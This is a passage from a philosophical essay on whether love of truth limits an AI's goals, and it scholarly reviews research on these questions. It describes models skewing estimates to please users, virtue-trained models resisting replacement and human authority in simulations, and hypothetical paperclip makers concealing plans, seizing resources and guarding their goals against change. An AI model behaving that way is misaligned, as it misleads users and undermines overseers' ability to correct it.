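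In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested fourteen models on invented data with a known right answer. The data covered prices at 50 hospitals over five years, and mergers had raised prices in three of the six departments. By the end, prices were 4.17% higher on average. The researchers asked each model either to determine the effect of the mergers, to show that they had raised prices, or to show that they had not. The data were the same every time, so an honest analyst would have reached the same estimate whichever request it was given.

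The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording were often the ones that changed their estimates most when the user wanted to see no effect. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave much smaller estimates. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill may explain both results. An analyst who knows many defensible ways to treat the data can choose the best one or the one that suits the client. Similarly, the strategic lawyer can work out what happened and then argue for either side.

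Their measure of integrity may exaggerate the pattern. It is the proportion by which a model's estimate falls under pressure, so a model that goes from 3% to 1% loses two thirds. A weak model that wrongly finds no effect under any wording loses nothing and appears to have perfect integrity. The study also used a single task, repeated with the hospitals relabelled as shops. One could object that "show that prices did not rise" is an instruction to make a case, and that a model can follow it without believing the result. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful analyst could present the findings favourably without changing the estimate. They are right about what a reliable analyst would do, but we can't tell from their experiment whether a model that changed its estimate had lost track of the truth or merely stopped reporting it. To find out, they would have had to ask it neutrally afterwards,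 much as Ren and colleagues did.

### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

Some researchers think a model's motives matter much less than its answers. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want AI systems to show intellectual virtues, including truthfulness, humility about what they know, and readiness to revise their beliefs. They take a functionalist view of these virtues: a system that reliably behaves in these ways does the same job as a virtuous person, whatever is going on inside it. This view is close to Sosa's reliabilism, and it suits anyone who has to decide whether to trust a machine. A patient who asks a model about a drug needs an accurate answer, and a warning if the model is unsure, whether or not the model cares about truth.

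Marchal and colleagues complain that current AI systems are not truth-seeking, because they pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as a high reward in training. Even functionalists have some reason to care about such motives, as evidence of how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tested. A model that checks its citations only for a reward, for example, may stop when it expects none. Marchal and colleagues also warn that an AI system working among others might learn that deceiving them, or withholding information, is the best way to reach its goal.

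Ren and colleagues looked for something like a motive by estimating how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones, based on its choices between descriptions such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less in the main test, which suggests that their honesty was more than a reaction to the wording of particular questions. But most of the descriptions are about treating other people fairly, and none is about wanting to find something out. The preference could also be instrumental, like that of an employee who prudently admits a costly mistake before her manager discovers it.

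If Marchal and colleagues are right that present systems don't seek truth, these systems may already refute the claim that capable reasoners must love truth. A defender of that claim could reply that present systems aren't capable enough to count. They rarely look for evidence against their own views and generally can't correct their mistakes without outside help. This is part of the evidence that they don't seek truth, but these are failures of reasoning as well as of motive. However, the claim about self-correction rests on research from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. If later systems learn to look for evidence against their own views because it earns more reward, the defender will no longer be able to attribute their lack of love of truth to a lack of ability.

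## Whether love of truth limits what a reasoner will do

Even if every highly capable reasoner loves truth, a defender of the argument from virtue to goals still has to show that this love limits the practical goals a reasoner can have. Whether it does depends on the form the love takes. A reasoner might treat knowledge as one of several things it wants, and give some of it up for money or safety. It might follow a rule against lying and self-deception, whatever the consequences. Or it might care about what other people know as well as what it knows itself. Any of these can exist without the others. The curious lawyer who reads the useless documents might lie to the next jury, an honest accountant may have no curiosity, and a teacher may care deeply about her pupils' knowledge but have stopped adding to her own.

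### Truth as one goal among others

Write *G* for how well a reasoner does by its practical goals, *K* for how much it knows, and *w* for the weight it gives to knowledge. If truth is simply one of its goals, it picks the option with the highest value of

*G* + *wK*

A reasoner that values each unit of knowledge at *w* will accept a loss of *k* units whenever the loss brings a practical gain of more than *wk*. A general who values victory at 100 and the books in an enemy library at 30 will shell the library, with regret, if that wins the battle. If he values the books at 130, he won't. But if he values only victory and knowledge, and somebody moves the books out first, he will shell the building regardless of who is still inside.

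In this form, love of truth rules out almost no practical goal outright. It conflicts directly only with goals that consist in ignorance, such as wanting never to learn anything about one's own past, and a reasoner that gives truth little weight can still pursue even those. For other goals, it changes how much the reasoner will give up to achieve them. A very curious paperclip maker would make far fewer clips, but the people who live above its mine might be no safer, because the maker could sacrifice them for knowledge instead of clips.

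Doctors have sacrificed people for knowledge. In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began to follow about 400 Black men with syphilis, and about 200 without it, in Macon County, Alabama. The doctors in this project, now known as the Tuskegee study, wanted to record how untreated syphilis progresses. They claimed to be treating the men for "bad blood", and they withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study went on until 1972, when a newspaper story exposed it. By then some of the men had died of syphilis, and some of the men's wives had caught it.

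We can't tell how much these doctors loved truth. Some had careers to protect, and racial contempt surely made the study easier to continue. But curing the men would have ended the record, so anyone who wanted that record had a reason to leave them ill, and the more they wanted it, the stronger that reason was. The study was also poor science, partly because many of the men got some treatment elsewhere, and one could fairly object that a real lover of truth would have seen this. But a better researcher could have designed a better study that was just as cruel.

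Dolin (2022), in *Epistemic Idolatry and Intellectual Vice*, argues that excessive devotion to research can be a fault in someone's love of truth itself. His example is the hero of Sinclair Lewis's novel *Arrowsmith*, who is so absorbed in bacteriology that he doesn't notice the hurt feelings of the people closest to him. America's entry into the First World War leaves him a little dazed, and he eventually abandons his wife and child to experiment undisturbed in the woods. Zagzebski has argued that an excess of intellectual motivation is only a moral imbalance, because the person loses no epistemic goods. Dolin answers that Arrowsmith loses a great many, since he misses most of what is going on around him. Dolin calls this fault epistemic idolatry, which means giving one particular epistemic good the devotion that belongs to truth as a whole.

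Dolin adapted this idea from the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes an idolater as someone who gives one good thing the devotion that belongs to goodness as a whole. Adams's version would protect people, because someone who loves everything good has to love justice. The adaptation loses that protection, since someone who loves truth as a whole has to want to know about injustice but need not mind it. A less idolatrous Arrowsmith would have noticed that his wife was unhappy, but whether he then stayed would have depended on how much he cared about her.

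### Truth as a rule

A rule against lying differs from a goal because no gain can outweigh it. Someone whose goal is to minimize lying will tell one lie to prevent five, but someone who follows the rule won't. The rule would have stopped the Tuskegee study as the doctors ran it, because the men probably wouldn't have kept coming back if the doctors had told them that they had a curable disease and nobody meant to cure it. A rule against self-deception would make Kelly's athlete turn down the hypnotist, even if false confidence would win her the race.

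Love of truth is a more direct reason not to deceive oneself than not to lie to others, because a liar deprives only other people of the truth. The doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, could record the men's symptoms scrupulously while lying to them.

A fanatic can keep both rules. An inquisitor might believe that burning one heretic saves hundreds of souls from damnation. He studies his opponents' arguments carefully, never believes anything because it is comforting, and tells the accused exactly what he will do. His honesty rules out forging confessions or falsely promising mercy, but it doesn't rule out the burning. Since his plan rests on a belief about souls, better evidence might one day persuade him to stop. A paperclip maker could be just as honest about its plan to melt down a town's bridges, and it may have no such mistake to correct, unless it has missed truths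 about what is worth pursuing.

Whether a paperclip maker could still seize a town's steel after truthfully disclosing its plan depends on how powerful it is. Suppose it can make 300 clips by honest trade, or try to seize the steel, which would yield 1,000 clips if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If it conceals the plan, it has a 90% chance of success, so the attempt yields an average of 900 clips. If it has to answer the townspeople's questions truthfully, the chance falls to 10% and the average to 100, so it trades. Later it builds better machines and has a 50% chance of beating a town that is on its guard. An open attack then yields an average of 500 clips, more than trade does, so the maker attacks without lying.

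Honesty protects people best from a reasoner that needs their trust, and less as the reasoner becomes more powerful. If the honesty rule forbids only false statements, even a weaker reasoner could refuse to answer, or could mislead people by mentioning a true fact, such as that it has just signed a ten-year trading contract.

### Other people's knowledge

Someone who cares about what other people know has a reason not to mislead them, and often a reason to tell them things they haven't asked about. *Epistemic Malevolence* (Baehr, 2010) examines the opposite attitude. Baehr takes malevolence to be opposition to the good as such. The malevolent person treats the good as an enemy and works against it, and this opposition is too deep a part of her to give up easily. Epistemic malevolence is opposition of this kind to knowledge and other epistemic goods. It can be impersonal, directed at knowledge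 itself, or personal, directed at another person's share of it.

A capable reasoner could hardly oppose all knowledge. Baehr imagines a campaigner who believes that claims to knowledge are nearly always attempts to dominate people, and who urges her friends to stop pursuing knowledge. She is malevolent if she treats knowledge as an enemy without good reason to think it bad. But to persuade her friends, she has to know what they care about and which arguments will move them, so Baehr concludes that she can't be opposed to all knowledge. An agent that planned well would have to make many exceptions, including for whatever knowledge its own plans required.

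A capable reasoner can much more easily oppose somebody else's knowledge. One of Baehr's examples is the demon Descartes imagined, who fills people's minds with falsehoods. To do this reliably, the demon has to keep track of the truth, and he might even treasure it as a private possession. Baehr would call him malevolent if he acted from spite or hatred, but is less sure about a demon who deceives for fun. Another example is O'Brien in Orwell's *1984*, who trains people not to notice logical errors and to accept contradictions. O'Brien attacks their ability to think more than their knowledge of facts. Baehr therefore counts free and rational thinking among the epistemic goods, since a person could know a great deal and still be badly off without it.

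Baehr also gives the real example of Sophia Auld, who began teaching Frederick Douglass to read while her family held him in slavery. Her husband stopped the lessons, and she later flew into rages and snatched newspapers from Douglass's hands. Baehr thinks that both of them treated Douglass's learning as an enemy. Yet the husband's main reason was practical, since he wanted Douglass to obey and thought that learning would make him unmanageable.

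Baehr and Tanesini both allow that malevolence can serve a further purpose, but Tanesini insists that it must involve ill will. In her example, an arrogant man keeps others ignorant only to stay ahead of them, and would leave them alone if they were no threat. She says he isn't malevolent, because he sees them as obstacles and not as enemies. The distinction matters for judging character, but it would have made little difference to Douglass. Most people who keep others ignorant probably want something else, as Auld did. Baehr thinks that someone who hates a person is more likely to attack her life, health or freedom than her knowledge.

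A strong enough concern for other people's knowledge therefore rules out many practical goals that honesty allows. It conflicts with slavery as the Aulds practised it, with government by censorship, and with any business whose customers would leave if they understood the product. It also gives a reason not to kill people, since the dead can't learn. If every excellent reasoner had this concern, the claim that love of truth limits practical goals would look much stronger.

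A responsibilist could argue that a lover of truth must care about other people's knowledge too. If truth is valuable in itself, its value shouldn't depend on who has it, so someone who cares only about her own knowledge loves possessing truth more than she loves truth. Similarly, we would doubt a man's love of music if he didn't want anyone else to hear it. But this argument supports caring about the total amount of knowledge, wherever it is. If a town's 1,000 people had one unit of knowledge each, and the land and energy that support them could instead run machines with 5,000 units in total, an agent that cared impartially about knowledge would replace the people with the machines. To protect the people, it would have to care about their share in particular, and an impartial love of truth gives it no reason to.

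An agent that cared only about each resident's share of knowledge might still lock the residents in a library for life. If it valued everything on Baehr's wider list of epistemic goods, it would let them choose what to read, but it would mind their hunger and loneliness only if these interfered with their thinking. To treat them well for their own sake, it would have to care about the residents themselves as well as what they know.

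### The argument that curiosity would keep people safe

Elon Musk has argued that a curious machine would protect people even without caring about them in this way. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said the best safety plan he could think of was to make an AI "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He meant curiosity as the machine's own goal, so a bonus that leaves an agent's best behaviour unchanged would not be enough.

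The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and learn the rest from simulations. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn enough about them and move on to studying something else.

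Simple arithmetic shows how serious this last problem is. If studying a population yields 10 units of knowledge in the first year and half as much in each year after that, it yields

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20

units in all. A pure truth-seeker would give up the population for any use of the same resources that yields 30, such as a large particle accelerator. If it could switch at any time, it would compare the two uses year by year. An accelerator that yields 3 units a year is worse than the population in the first two years, when people yield 10 and 5, and better from the third year on, when they yield 2.5 or less. The people would last two years. If they were ten times as interesting, and yielded 100 units in the first year, they would last six.

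Musk could reply that human beings don't become less interesting at that rate, or at all. They keep writing music, founding cities and surprising one another, and perhaps a civilisation yields 10 units every year for as long as it exists. Then the truth-seeker would never get bored, but it would still prefer anything that yielded 11 a year. Alexander asks whether human beings are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and what a curious AI would do if they weren't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise the same problem in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths.

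A better defence of Musk's argument is the value of keeping options open. A truth-seeker can't foresee every question it will want to ask, and it can't bring back a population it has destroyed. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it will someday want an answer only living people could supply, and that this answer would be worth 200 units. This adds 20 units to the 20 it expects from its present studies, and the total of 40 exceeds the accelerator's 30. The accelerator could also be built in many other places, while Earth is the only inhabited planet as far as anyone knows. An ideal curious agent might well preserve humanity for these reasons, so I think Musk's argument has some force against extinction.

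The value of keeping options open has much less force against mistreatment. A zoo or a breeding colony would preserve the source of answers as well as a free society would, and the question worth 200 units might be how people behave in a famine. Alexander also expects a curious superintelligence to scan everybody and dispose of the originals. If the scans could answer every question that living people could, keeping options open would no longer be a reason to protect anyone.

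Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Developers reward behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that explored lost cities and the moons of Neptune during training might turn out to want to know everything about every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. If it measured interest by complexity, it might prefer random noise to people, like the agent in front of the noisy television. Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and later to stop. Being able to stop it matters even more if Musk is right that AI could leave all human beings powerless after as little as five years, a view reported in The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*

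Yudkowsky and Soares take xAI's own model, Grok, as evidence for this objection. In 2025, under an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that instructing a model to be frank isn't enough to make it truthful. But Grok evidently didn't love truth, so the episode isn't evidence about how a reasoner that did would treat people.

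Musk's later remarks aren't all consistent. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, but wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. Wanting to watch a disaster is different from wanting to cause one, but it does show that someone can expect harm and still be curious. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* (The News, 2026) quoted a widely shared video in which he repeated that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". He added that nobody should teach an AI to lie. That is a separate safeguard, because a curious AI might have good reasons to lie to the people it was studying.

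In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's interpretation, and Musk sounded different when he talked to *Tablet* magazine in December 2026. According to the edited Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he still counted himself on humanity's side and hoped that superintelligent machines would be friendly guardians. He also praised a proposal that an AI should maximise humanity's collective freedom of action, provided nobody uses it to harm others.

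In the same interview, Musk said he wanted to give AI the American values of freedom of action and thought. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as saying "Those values are not worldwide", but he liked them. This was a change from 2023, when he had hoped to avoid choosing whose values to build in. He didn't say that curiosity had turned out to be insufficient, and he may always have meant it as one part of a larger plan. But a machine that valued people's freedom would have a reason to leave them alone even when it was no longer curious about them.

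### Training a model on Aristotle's virtues

Two experiments from 2026 might seem to test how a lover of truth behaves, because in both of them researchers trained language models on virtues that include truthfulness. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) wrote three constitutions, or lists of principles: one based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, one based on his claim that some people are slaves by nature, and a generic set of rules for a helpful and harmless assistant. A language model criticised and rewrote answers to fit one of the constitutions, and the researchers then trained other models, or in some cases the same one, on the rewritten answers.

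They tested the trained models on 779 statements about topics such as power, wealth and human oversight, asking whether each was something the model would say. Models with the virtuous constitution most often gave answers that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, and models with the subordinate constitution did so least often. Larger virtuous models also resisted more than subordinate ones in simulated workplaces where people tried to replace them or reduce their authority. But the subordinate models were more willing to help users do harm, for example by making weapons. The virtuous models were about as safe as the generic ones in this respect.

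This experiment doesn't isolate concern for truth. One of the ten articles in the virtuous constitution concerns truth. It requires the assistant to present only what it judges to be accurate and to mark its uncertainty. This rule covers what the assistant asserts and doesn't require curiosity. Other articles require the assistant to treat instructions as matters for its own judgment, to resist pressure from rewards and approval, and to regard its own flourishing as its ultimate good. Those are much more likely to make a model object to human control. The researchers didn't train a model on the truth article alone or on the other nine without it.

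The generic constitution also has an article on honesty and truthfulness. When the researchers gave a generic model more training of the same kind, its share of dangerous answers didn't change significantly, but training it on the virtuous constitution raised that share. So a rule of honesty probably didn't cause the increase, though this is weak evidence because the two constitutions differ in many other ways.

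Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, again combined truth with virtues such as temperance and justice. They trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on a virtuous constitution, a subordinate one, and two others based on consequentialism and on Kant's ethics. Copies whose safety examples were all of one sort, such as refusals to help with harassment, still became safer on other subjects and came to endorse the ethical opinions that went with their constitution.

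The researchers explain this by proposing that language models learn many human characters from their training text, and that a little further training can bring out a whole character. If so, a model trained only to love truth might also acquire other traits of the truth-lovers in that text. These could include a reluctance to hurt people, although some truth-lovers in fiction, such as Martin Arrowsmith, are willing to put people at risk to find an answer. Researchers could test this by training one model on the truth article alone and another on a demand for curiosity, then comparing how each treats people who get in the way of its finding an answer.

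## Whether open-mindedness would change a reasoner's own goals

A reasoner that weighs truth against paperclips still wants paperclips. Open-mindedness might have a more drastic effect, by convincing the reasoner that paperclips were never worth wanting. People do give up careers, feuds and political causes after thinking honestly about them. If every excellent reasoner examined its goals like this and corrected the bad ones, intelligence would limit goals even if truth never competed with them. The argument goes:

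1. An open-minded and humble reasoner questions its goals as well as its beliefs.
2. There are truths about which goals are worth pursuing.
3. Good inquiry finds those truths.
4. A reasoner that finds them comes to want what is worth pursuing.
5. So an excellent reasoner ends up with worthwhile goals.

Someone could be a model of open-mindedness and still reject steps 2 and 4, which are about morality and motivation.

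### Whether there are truths about goals to find

Moral realists believe in objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers specialising in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26% anti-realism.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis sometimes appeal to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If his preference is objectively irrational, they argue, a mind far cleverer than ours would notice this, just as it would notice that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. But Parfit stipulated that no false belief explains the man's preference. He knows that pain will hurt as much on Tuesday as on Wednesday, and that the names of the days are a convention. If he is making a mistake, learning more facts of this kind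 won't correct it.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of Bostrom's thesis and leaves moral realism aside. He wants to know which goals engineers could give a machine, and he thinks philosophers can't currently settle their dispute about realism with evidence. If the anti-realists are right, open-mindedness has a much smaller role in changing a reasoner's goals. Baehr thinks taking a rival view seriously is virtuous only if it might reasonably help one reach the truth, and on the anti-realist view, no claim about what is worth pursuing for its own sake is truer than another. A reasoner could still discover that its goals conflict or rest on false beliefs.

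If there are moral truths, a superintelligence seems well placed to find them. In Dung's summary, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine better than us at every other kind of reasoning should be better at moral reasoning too. Other critics add that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, even though numbers, like moral facts, can't be seen or touched.

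The comparison with calculus is doubtful, because a mistake in calculus leads to contradictions or to practical failures such as a collapsed bridge, while a consistent preference for paperclips leads to neither. Reasoning can make a thinker's views more coherent, but many different sets of views may be equally coherent, and her starting point may determine which one she reaches.

Human beings may have started with flawed values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. Perhaps we favour our own children because parents who did so left more descendants. If so, our strong conviction that our children matter more than other people's is poor evidence that they do. A language model that learned its morals from human writing would start with the same values.

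### Whether knowing what is worthwhile makes a reasoner want it

Moral internalism, in the strong form that Dung considers, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is to some extent motivated to do it. Olle Häggström pointed out that if this is true, and if there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then a superintelligence must be motivated to act morally.

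About 41% of the specialists in the survey accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% towards the opposite view. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both views. Dung thinks that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

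Dung grants the strong view for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. He considers amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call a duty. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgment, not that it would stop.

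Häggström could answer that such a machine lacks a piece of knowledge and so isn't a superintelligence. That may be a fair use of the word. But Dung's point is that the machine lacks a motive, and lacking one doesn't make it any worse at prediction or planning.

A more promising objection comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that minds learn to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations together, so that each ability depends on the other. If he is right, removing a machine's moral sense might damage the rest of its intelligence. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis concerns motives, and that a machine could reason very well about morality without caring about it. But responding properly to somebody's pain may include being moved by it. In that case, Railton's hypothesis is the claim Dung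 says a critic must establish, that a mind can't acquire certain abilities without certain goals.

There is still little evidence that Railton's hypothesis holds for machines. Psychopaths are human, and Railton claims only that morality might be the usual result of developing general intelligence, not the only possible one. Against the hypothesis, Dung points out that the same reinforcement learning methods work with almost any reward. Programs trained on video games, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether a program could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from such arbitrary rewards.

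### Gandhi's pill

Müller and Cannon think that if people can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence could too. Dung agrees that it could, but thinks it might have no motive to change them. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis illustrate this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he expects he would then murder people, and he now thinks that would be terrible. Similarly, an AI that makes paperclips would refuse a change that made it care about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

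Write *U* for the agent's present goal and *V* for the goal the pill would give it. Let *a*ᵤ be the plan that does best by *U*, and *a*ᵥ the plan that does best by *V*. Then:

E[*U*(*a*ᵤ)] ≥ E[*U*(*a*ᵥ)]

An agent that changes its standard, without learning anything or gaining new options, can't expect to do better by its original standard *U*, since by definition no plan does better by *U* than *a*ᵤ. Good's theorem is about an agent that keeps its standard and learns something that helps it choose, which it can't expect to lose by doing.

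The inequality fails if other agents respond to the change. Suppose the maker expects to make 1,000 clips without the pill. The people of a nearby town will sell their steel only to a maker that sincerely cares about them, and a maker that cared about them would still turn the steel into 1,500 clips. The maker should then take the pill, because it would make more clips that way. Dung accepts that in exceptional cases an agent has an instrumental reason to change its final goal.

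Human beings do seem to revise their final goals, and Dung has two replies. The first is that our final goals may really be basic drives for things like food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't convincing, because a banker who becomes a monk doesn't seem to have found a better way of getting food. The second reply, that human beings and machines may differ, is stronger. The banker's change shows that some minds revise their goals on reflection, but not that every possible mind would.

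### Closed-minded or uninterested

Gandhi isn't closed-minded when he refuses the pill, because a pill gives him no reason to think that murder is right. Arguments do give reasons, and if a philosopher argues to the paperclip maker that paperclips are worthless, its response will depend on how the argument could affect it.

If no argument can change the maker's goal, it can still study moral philosophy as thoroughly as the strategic lawyer studies the prosecution's case, perhaps to predict how people will behave. It might conclude that the philosopher is right. It would still choose plans by working out how many paperclips each would produce, which is a question of fact, without considering which goals are justified. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis conclude that a maker that kills people for their atoms is uninterested in the value of human life rather than disagreeing with us about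 it, just as Kelly is uninterested in whether Russell was left-handed. The maker may be open-minded in Baehr's general sense, because it can set aside its usual way of looking at things whenever that helps it answer a question it has.

Suppose an argument could change the maker's goal. The maker expects to make 1,000 clips if it doesn't listen. If it listens, the philosopher has a 30% chance of converting it, in which case it will make only 20. Listening therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 20 = 706 clips, so the maker will refuse unless it expects to learn something worth at least 294 clips. This maker is closed-minded in an ordinary sense, because it avoids a view for fear of coming to accept it. It is also reasoning well by its own standards, like Ulysses's crew, who row past the sirens with wax in their ears. So a reasoner whose goals an argument could reform has a practical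 reason not to hear it.

If the paperclip maker loved truth enough to value understanding the philosopher's argument as much as 300 clips, it would listen, and the philosopher might persuade it to change its goal. A lover of truth in Pritchard's sense also has a reason to ask which goals are worth pursuing even if nobody else raises the question, since the answer must be one of the most important truths. But a curious maker whose goal no argument could change would learn the answer and go on making paperclips. Love of truth motivates a reasoner to find out what is worthwhile, but something else would have to make the reasoner want it.

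### Goals that rest on a mistake

Inquiry can also undermine a goal without revealing any moral truth. For example, a hermit's only final goal might be to please a god who doesn't exist, though she thinks there is an even chance that he does. If he doesn't, nothing she does can please him, so all plans are equally worthless to her. Learning that he doesn't exist could therefore never lead her to a plan she would count as better than prayer, and by Good's reasoning the information is worth nothing to her. She has a practical reason to find out what the god wants but none to find out whether he exists, though she would want to know that too if she loved truth.

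Even strong evidence that the god doesn't exist might not change what she does. If she thought the chance of his existence was one in a million, she would go on praying, because nothing else matters to her. If she became certain that he didn't exist, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. But suppose she has a second goal, tending her garden, and can't pursue both. If she values pleasing the god at 100 and tending the garden at 1, she will switch to the garden once the chance of his existence falls below 1%. The evidence would then have transformed her life without changing how much she valued either goal.

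Most people's goals aren't this precise, so someone who loses her faith may have to reinterpret what she wanted. She might decide that she had really cared about kindness, which she thought her god commanded, or about the company of other worshippers. Her original goal doesn't determine which of these to pursue.

Sometimes logic settles what a goal means. Armstrong considers an agent whose goal is to disprove, within classical logic, the rule that lets us infer *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*". It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. An agent that wanted as much phlogiston as possible would be in a worse position, because phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. After learning about oxygen, the agent might decide to collect fuel, remove oxygen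 from the air, or give up. The facts about burning don't determine which of these best fits its old goal.

The clearest way open-mindedness can change a reasoner's goals is by correcting false beliefs that those goals presuppose, because this doesn't depend on moral realism or internalism. But it affects only goals that presuppose something false, and the goal of making paperclips presupposes only that there can be paperclips. Even when a mistaken goal is replaced, the new one may be no better.

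### Taylor on beliefs and values

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that the hermit's problem is general. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues that every goal describes the world in some vocabulary, and that more intelligent agents replace their vocabularies with more realistic ones. Even a paperclip maker would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip. She compares the change in vocabulary to having a floor plan of a house and then finding that the house has more rooms, connected differently. Someone would have to distort the old plan to make it fit the real house.

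Taylor thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents want the same things. She rejects both the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases and the view that it is no harder for an intelligent agent to pursue a goal for its own sake than to work out how to achieve it. She also doubts that most minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay fixed.

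One of her arguments concerns consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and can repeat the cycle until they run out of money. A more intelligent agent would notice this and change one of its preferences. So thinking can change what an agent wants, though an agent can pursue paperclips as consistently as happiness.

Another argument is that we can't read an agent's values off its behaviour. Recall the paperclip maker that valued the mill at 60 clips and the mine, with its even chance of ore and 100 clips, at 50. Imagine a second agent that gives ore a two-thirds chance but cares only half as much about each clip if there is ore. It values the two options as follows:

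- mill: ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 60 = 40
- mine: ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 0 ≈ 33

Both figures are two thirds of the first agent's, and the same would be true of any other option, so the two agents always make the same choices. Taylor infers that since intelligence clearly affects an agent's beliefs, it probably affects its values too. This inference is too quick, because the two lawyers also behave alike in court but want different things. If we could look inside the two agents, we might find that one really does expect ore more strongly than the other. Taylor herself rates this argument below the one about consistency.

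Taylor also argues that people who think hard about their values notice arbitrary distinctions in them and remove them. Peter Singer, for example, rejects much of conventional morality for utilitarian reasons. She finds it hard to describe such changes as learning new facts while keeping the same values. She may well be right about human beings, but a paperclip maker that examined its goal for arbitrary distinctions might conclude only that paperclips count equally wherever they are.

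Her view offers little reassurance, because she denies that it implies a superintelligence would be morally good. She guesses very roughly that the angle between intelligence and values is three degrees, where a right angle would mean they were independent, but admits that it is unclear what the number would measure.

### Land's will-to-think

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that a mind comes to want intelligence itself, a desire he calls the will-to-think in writings that Taylor examines in *Book Review Xenosystems*. Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, because he could follow the reasoning only after taking it. Land thinks Gandhi should take the pill. He argues that refusing would mean trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, which he considers self-defeating.

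A commenter on *Book Review Xenosystems* points out that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what it means to preserve one's values. Taylor replies that the pill isn't meant to be realistic and that ordinary thinking also makes people smarter and changes their values. The commenter answers that some people think about the foundations of morality, conclude that there are no moral truths, and keep the values they had.

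Land's question is also not entirely neutral. Gandhi should trust a more intelligent version of himself to do right only if intelligence leads people towards what is right, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a paperclip maker is offered a pill that would make it more intelligent but might change its goal. It expects to make 1,000 clips without the pill, 10,000 if it takes the pill and its goal survives, and none if its goal doesn't. It should take the pill if its goal has more than a one in ten chance of surviving. It would be taking that risk to get more paperclips, even though it might lose interest in them.

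*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a Darwinian version of Land's view. It argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, goals that involve becoming more intelligent and keeping options open have an advantage, so neither human morality nor paperclips would win in the end. That may be a good prediction about some populations of agents. But a capable paperclip maker would also seek intelligence and options as a means to making paperclips, so it isn't clear how much it would lose to rivals that valued intelligence and options for their own sake. Selection also works by replacing some agents with others, which doesn't require any agent to question its own goals.

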